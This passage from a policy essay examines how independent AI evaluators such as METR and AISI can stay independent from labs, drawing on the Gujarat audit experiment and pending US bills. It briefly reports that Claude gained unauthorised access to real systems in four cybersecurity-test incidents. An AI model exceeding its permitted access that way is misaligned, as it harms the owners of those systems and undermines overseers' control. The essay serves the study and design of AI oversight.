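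METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September was less separate from Anthropic's work. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. This resembles the joint briefing document on aducanumab, although METR disclosed the arrangement.

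### What closer access changed

In October Anthropic began giving METR access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In November METR published its first results from a period of close access. Its staff had done the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

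In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models available in mid-July was low. But METR disagreed on a point that could affect Anthropic's decisions. It thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

Using only Anthropic's models, METR estimated that capabilities had recently grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When it included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR didn't know which figure was closer to the truth, but it would have missed this uncertainty if it had used only Anthropic's data.

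The drawback was secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors, which is a fair reason, and METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But other researchers can't check how well the evidence supports those conclusions, so they have to trust METR much more than they did in October, when it had seen less.

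An outside reviewer may help even before the review starts. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR's request led Anthropic's staff to look at their files again, although METR hadn't spotted the gap itself.

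### METR's ties to the labs

The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) says flatly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with lab staff. SE Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

METR takes no cash from labs for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, which SE Gyges values at millions of dollars. The foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation from which METR later separated. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these risk reports that METR reviewed.

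 For that review, METR read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's own internal review, which may have brought its judgement closer to Anthropic's.

SE Gyges suspects that a more recent $10 million grant, which reached METR through a RAND Corporation programme, was Coefficient Giving's money by design, but admits having no proof. Other evaluators also have ties to the labs. Transluce, a nonprofit, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Hiring both METR and Transluce would therefore not guarantee two unrelated opinions about Anthropic.

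SE Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. In the formula, too few staff would raise $m$, because METR would miss more flaws of every kind, while friendships and a common outlook would raise $r$. More money could fix the staff shortage without affecting the social ties.

METR's record doesn't support the strongest version of this criticism. A reviewer that was simply protecting Anthropic would hardly have called its evidence "far from adequate" or suggested that its models had crossed a warning threshold. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in October 2025 and again in May, October and November 2026, and criticism of the evidence harms a lab much less than a finding that its models are too dangerous to use. The risk may have been low each time, so the pattern doesn't show that METR was lenient. However,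 METR has yet to show that it would reject such a conclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's embedded staff inevitably depend on Anthropic for access, equipment and office space. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff may have fewer friends in AI labs and different ideas about what could go wrong.

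None of these organisations has a standing duty to review the government institutes. METR's planned review of AISI's July incident would come closest to the reactor committee's work, because it would examine the work of a public reviewer. But AISI arranged that review itself after the incident, whereas the law requires the reactor committee to examine new reactors before they operate.

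## Rules that let an institute work closely and still judge independently

A lab that picks its own reviewer and can end the arrangement at any time, as Anthropic can with METR, has power over that reviewer even if it never uses it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same power over the pollution auditors they hired. Four economists tested having someone else choose, pay and check the auditors, and their results are the strongest evidence that such rules can make reviewers more honest.

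### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit, which most of them bought from a private audit firm. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, the regulator could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.

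Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to recheck 20% of the readings.
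- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but rechecks found 59% of plants over it. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut that share to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from better auditors joining the scheme.

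Pollution at the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Those plants faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly over. The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on false reports. Part of the estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

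Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Two years may be too short to show whether the people doing the rechecks would eventually collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI testing

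Rechecking carries over best to model evaluations. A second team can rerun a random fifth of an evaluation on the same version of the model and compare the results. If an evaluator misreported five results, the second team would have a 67% chance ($1 - 0.8^5$) of rechecking at least one of them. Model outputs vary between runs, so the team would have to look for a pattern of discrepancies and not treat a single one as proof.

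Paying reviewers from a central fund carries over too, and AISI and CAISI already have public money. Random assignment is harder because there are few labs and few capable evaluators, and each evaluator needs time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where reviewers need this kind of learning time. Accuracy bonuses carry over least well. The engineering colleges could check a reading by measuring the smoke again, but there is no agreed answer to whether a model's half-finished attack counts as dangerous.

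Gujarat's auditors also knew they were inventing numbers. An institute's reviewers are more likely to be sincerely lenient, and the experiment provides little evidence about how to correct that. The plants cleaned up because an honest report could lead to a penalty, which AISI cannot impose.

### One team to advise and another to judge

An institute could have one team advise a lab on its tests and safeguards, and a second team judge the results. The second team would have no earlier decision of its own to defend, which should reduce the self-review threat. The evidence for this is modest, because the two replications of Staw's investment experiment had conflicting results on whether responsibility for a choice matters. Under the accountants' code, separate teams are also not a sufficient safeguard for the most important clients.

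Judges need authority as well as separation. The FDA's statisticians could only object to aducanumab while others approved it. At a testing institute, the judges should make the final decision, and their managers should not also be responsible for keeping the lab happy.

The main drawback is the extra staff time, because two groups must learn about the same model. A small institute could reduce this by having the advisers hand over their logs and technical notes, but not their opinion of whether the lab should pass. It could also borrow judges from another country's institute.

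### Agreements that say when they lapse

Even when an agreement covers only method, its assumptions can stop being true, so it should list the events that would reopen it. On the 737 MAX, any increase in the power of MCAS would have been a useful trigger. For an AI model, the list might include a new tool, a longer time limit, a successful attack by an outsider or a hazard that neither side had considered.

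The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, contains a trigger of this kind. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is partly circular, since somebody must first decide that the change needs an assessment. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to regulations.

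Numerical triggers are easier to enforce, but a developer can stay just below them. Schuett and colleagues describe the same trade-off in regulation generally, where specific rules give developers more certainty but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A sensible trigger therefore states both a number and its purpose, so the judges can also act when a change defeats the purpose without reaching the number. This makes planning harder for the lab, which might have to repeat a test weeks before launch. The case for triggers rests on accident investigations, and nobody seems to have tested triggers experimentally.

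### Tests the lab hasn't seen

A held-back test stops a lab from training its model on the questions, whether deliberately or by accident. In Gujarat, plants knew their audit dates in advance and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day, but they didn't know when the recheckers would come. This is a reason to expect surprise to help, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

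Held-back tests are expensive because the institute has to write new questions for the next model once the lab has seen the old ones. If the model runs on the lab's computers with logging on, the lab can read the questions as soon as the test starts. The lab also can't check in advance whether the questions are fair. One solution is to show the lab a sample of similar questions, then let it challenge the real ones after the judges have recorded the score. The lab could still get a faulty question thrown out, but the judges would have to explain in writing why they removed it.

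### Records and protected dissent

A log of every substantive contact between a lab and an institute would make informal influence easier to detect. The FDA kept no such log of its work with Biogen on aducanumab. For each contact, a good log records the date, the participants, what the lab asked for and what the institute changed as a result. The institute can publish it some months after release, with dangerous details and trade secrets removed.

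The record has to be made at the time, because people can't reliably reconstruct months of calls. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticises the FRONTIER Act for lacking such records. Keeping a record makes people somewhat less candid, and those who want to avoid it may talk in the corridor instead. The record may also come too late to change a decision, so publishing it helps mostly by making reviewers expect scrutiny.

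Staff who disagree need a way to raise objections without going through their manager. Many of the FAA safety staff who answered a survey doubted that anyone would address their concerns, and the agency was slow to deal with complaints of pressure at Boeing. A protected channel should lead to someone outside the team's chain of command, who must answer within a fixed time, before release if possible. The institute should also attach unresolved objections to its published findings. Some objections will be wrong, and answering them takes time, but that is a fairly small drawback compared with missing a serious flaw.

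The proposals for AI focus more on staff at the labs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for licensing AI models, calls for stronger protection for industry whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, also has a whistleblower section, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A government tester who thinks a manager has softened a report may need as much protection.

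### Rotation

Rotating reviewers limits how long personal loyalties can build up, but it was not enough in Gujarat, where auditors falsely passed 29% of readings even though the three-year limit already applied. A new auditor had the same reason to please the plant as the old one, because the plant still chose and paid the auditor.

Rotation might help more at an institute where money is not the problem, though the evidence for this is weak. It also wastes knowledge, because reviewers have to learn a new lab's systems each time they move. If that takes three months, it uses 25% of a reviewer's time when they change labs every year and about 8% when they change every three years. A reasonable compromise is to rotate the lead judge every two or three years and keep some experienced specialists. Rotation also won't prevent leniency toward a future employer, which cooling-off rules address more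 directly.

### Money and access a lab can't withdraw

A legal right of access to models, logs and staff would remove much of the pressure on an institute to soften its reports. It might also make labs more cautious about what they write down or volunteer. No experiment has tested this safeguard for AI, but AISI's temporary loss of access in 2026 shows why it matters.

A legal right against labs wouldn't protect an institute from its own government, as CAISI's pause in publishing shows. Transformer argues that putting CAISI's role into law would help protect it from political influence. A legal duty to publish would help more. It could allow exceptions for secrets, as long as someone outside CAISI could check that the exceptions were justified.

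A right of access is of little use without enough staff to exercise it, and more money is proving hard to get. Transformer reports that the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but a procedural rule kept the House science committee from adding anything close to that amount to a separate bill in June.

### A public-interest group with the regulator's powers

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator and a company cooperate best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but that these repeated dealings also make capture easier. They proposed tripartism, which adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group would have access to all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same legal standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

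In AI testing, such a group could notice a hazard missing from the list before anyone ran a test. It would also make it harder for a lab and an institute to agree privately that an awkward question was out of scope. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that companies might capture the group too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

The main difficulty is that some AI tests contain details that would help people build weapons, so the group's members would need security clearance and couldn't share everything with their supporters. Groups also have interests of their own. Laffont and Tirole's model included environmentalists who wanted the agency to hide evidence, and a group opposed to AI might likewise object to any result that allowed a release. Legal standing would be of little use at AISI, which enforces no law against the labs. A more realistic version would let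 the group read the plan and the contact log, and require AISI to answer the group's objections in public.

Tripartism addresses shared habits of mind better than most of the other safeguards, because the third party has no stake in the relationship between the other two. But the case for it rests on theory and examples, with no trial comparable to the one in Gujarat.

### Private evaluators or a public body

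Another approach is to let several private evaluators compete. The government sets the standard and licenses the evaluators, and each lab must hire one. Supporters think competition would produce better tests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". Fathom, which supports licensing, likes that the FRONTIER Act wouldn't fix one testing method in law and would let the government revoke a bad evaluator's licence.

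Competition can also weaken evaluations, because a lab may prefer the cheapest or most lenient evaluator, and evaluators who want its business next year will know this. Gujarat's auditors already needed a government certificate, so licensing alone doesn't prevent the problem.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private evaluators. In the model, companies see how good their evaluator is before deciding how careful to be. Paying evaluators only when they catch unsafe behaviour doesn't work, because companies behave safely when their evaluator is good, so a good evaluator catches nothing and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues would instead pay evaluators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

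This only works if the government finds enough of the dangers that evaluators miss. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $1 million more than a superficial one, a superficial evaluator will miss a real danger, and the government discovers the miss one time in ten. A superficial evaluator then loses a tenth of its fee on average, so thorough work pays only if the fee is more than $10 million. If the government discovered half of the misses, the fee would only have to exceed $2 million. Private evaluators therefore still need a capable public body to check them, as Bova and colleagues also conclude. Their basic model matches companies with evaluators instead of letting companies choose, so it doesn't show how much harm companies would do by shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

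*Certified Safe* gives the main role to a public regulator. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and decide whether to allow release. A developer couldn't shop for a more lenient regulator in the same country, but the regulator would be judging a plan it had helped design.

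The plan is modelled on FAA certification, which *Certified Safe* calls "remarkably successful", citing a figure of only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and it is a poor reason to copy how the FAA agrees on plans without also adopting the changes Congress made after those crashes.

A public body that assigned private evaluators to labs and paid them from a levy would combine the better parts of both approaches. Evaluators could still compete to develop good tests, and the public body could give weaker evaluators less work. This arrangement is also the closest to the Gujarat experiment.

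### The bills before Congress

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would issue the licences, a job the June draft gave to CAISI's director.

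Anthropic circulated a rival draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions. This section's description of the FRONTIER Act's provisions is based on the bill's text and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
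|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that have shown the government their independence from the AI industry and an adequate testing plan | Organisations that register with the Commerce Department, without a licence |
| Who hires them | The developer | The developer, which may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Reporting imminent catastrophic risk | To the commerce secretary within 72 hours | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
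| Blocking a model | The commerce secretary can issue a temporary order, which the developer can challenge | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |

According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI objected that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Banning fees that depend on the result would help only a little, because the developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft, but the imprecise wording it admitted to was about state laws, not evaluators.

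The FRONTIER Act deals with shopping better, though not completely. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. This resembles the incentive Bova and colleagues recommend, and losing a licence would cost an evaluator much more than one fee. Rep. Trahan's office says evaluators would also have access to unredacted records at any time, and the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report on their independence every year.

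But the developer still chooses its evaluator, and the standard is vague. The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who wanted to please a lab could take an optimistic view of the benefits, whereas Gujarat's auditors had to misreport a number to pass a dirty plant.

Other provisions would affect evaluators' independence. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft would shield evaluators from liability. This could protect them from a lab that threatened to sue over a harsh report, but it could also make careless approval less risky for them. Transformer reports that the same draft wouldn't require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

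OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A lab's support is a reason to look closely at how labs will choose their auditors, though it doesn't make the audits weak. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

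### A hypothetical evaluation from plan to sign-off

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in six months, and a public institute with a legal right of access will test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. The institute has adopted the safeguards above.

| Time before release | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | The advisers and the lab | They agree on the hazards, the test method and a maximum score of 20%. The advisers give the lab 50 sample tasks and log every meeting |
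| Five months | A public-interest group with security clearance | It reads the plan and objects that the model will have no internet search. The advisers add search and publish their answer later |
| Four months | The judges, who took no part in the plan | They write 50 similar tasks and keep them from the lab and the advisers |
| Two months | The lab | It freezes the model and gives the judges access, with logging off |
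| Seven weeks | The judges | They run all 100 tasks |
| Six weeks | Testers from another country's institute | They rerun a random 20% of the tasks and compare the results |

Under the agreement, the lab must add safeguards and take a new test if the score on either set is above 20%. A passing score doesn't guarantee approval, and nobody may raise the limit after seeing the results.

The model solves 5 of the 50 sample tasks, or 10%, but 15 of the 50 held-back tasks, or 30%. If its true success rate were 10% on both sets, it would solve 11 or more of the held-back tasks only about 1% of the time. The rerun gives similar results, so a mistake by the judges probably doesn't explain the difference.

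The lab argues that the held-back tasks are easier. To check, the judges run an older model that was never exposed to either set, and it solves 9 sample tasks and 10 held-back ones. This makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the two sets are equally hard. The lab then searches its training records, which the judges have a right to inspect, and finds that engineers trying to make the model safer had trained it to refuse requests resembling the sample tasks, which made the sample score useless.

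The lab asks the judges to average the two scores, which would give exactly 20%. The judges refuse because the agreement sets the limit for each set separately. The advisers tell the lab which kinds of attack succeeded, without revealing the tasks, and help it choose new safeguards. The judges then write another 50 tasks because the lab has now learned something about the old ones.

Four weeks before the planned release, the model with its new safeguards solves 6 of the new tasks, or 12%. The lead judge is ready to sign, but a colleague objects that a model with a true success rate of 20% would solve this few about 10% of the time. The colleague thinks the evidence is too weak for a decision that could expose hospitals to attack, and takes the objection to an official outside the team, who has ten days to answer.

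The official agrees and asks for 50 more tasks. Writing and running them delays the release by three weeks. The lab reluctantly accepts the delay because the agreement allows extra tests when a result is uncertain. The model solves 5 of the new tasks, bringing its total to 11 out of 100. A model with a true rate of 20% would solve 11 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

The lead judge signs a statement that the evidence supports releasing this version with these safeguards. The statement lapses if the lab changes the safeguards, learns of an attack that gets around them, or gives the model new tools. Six months later, the institute publishes the contact log, both failed explanations for the first result, and the colleague's objection with the official's answer.
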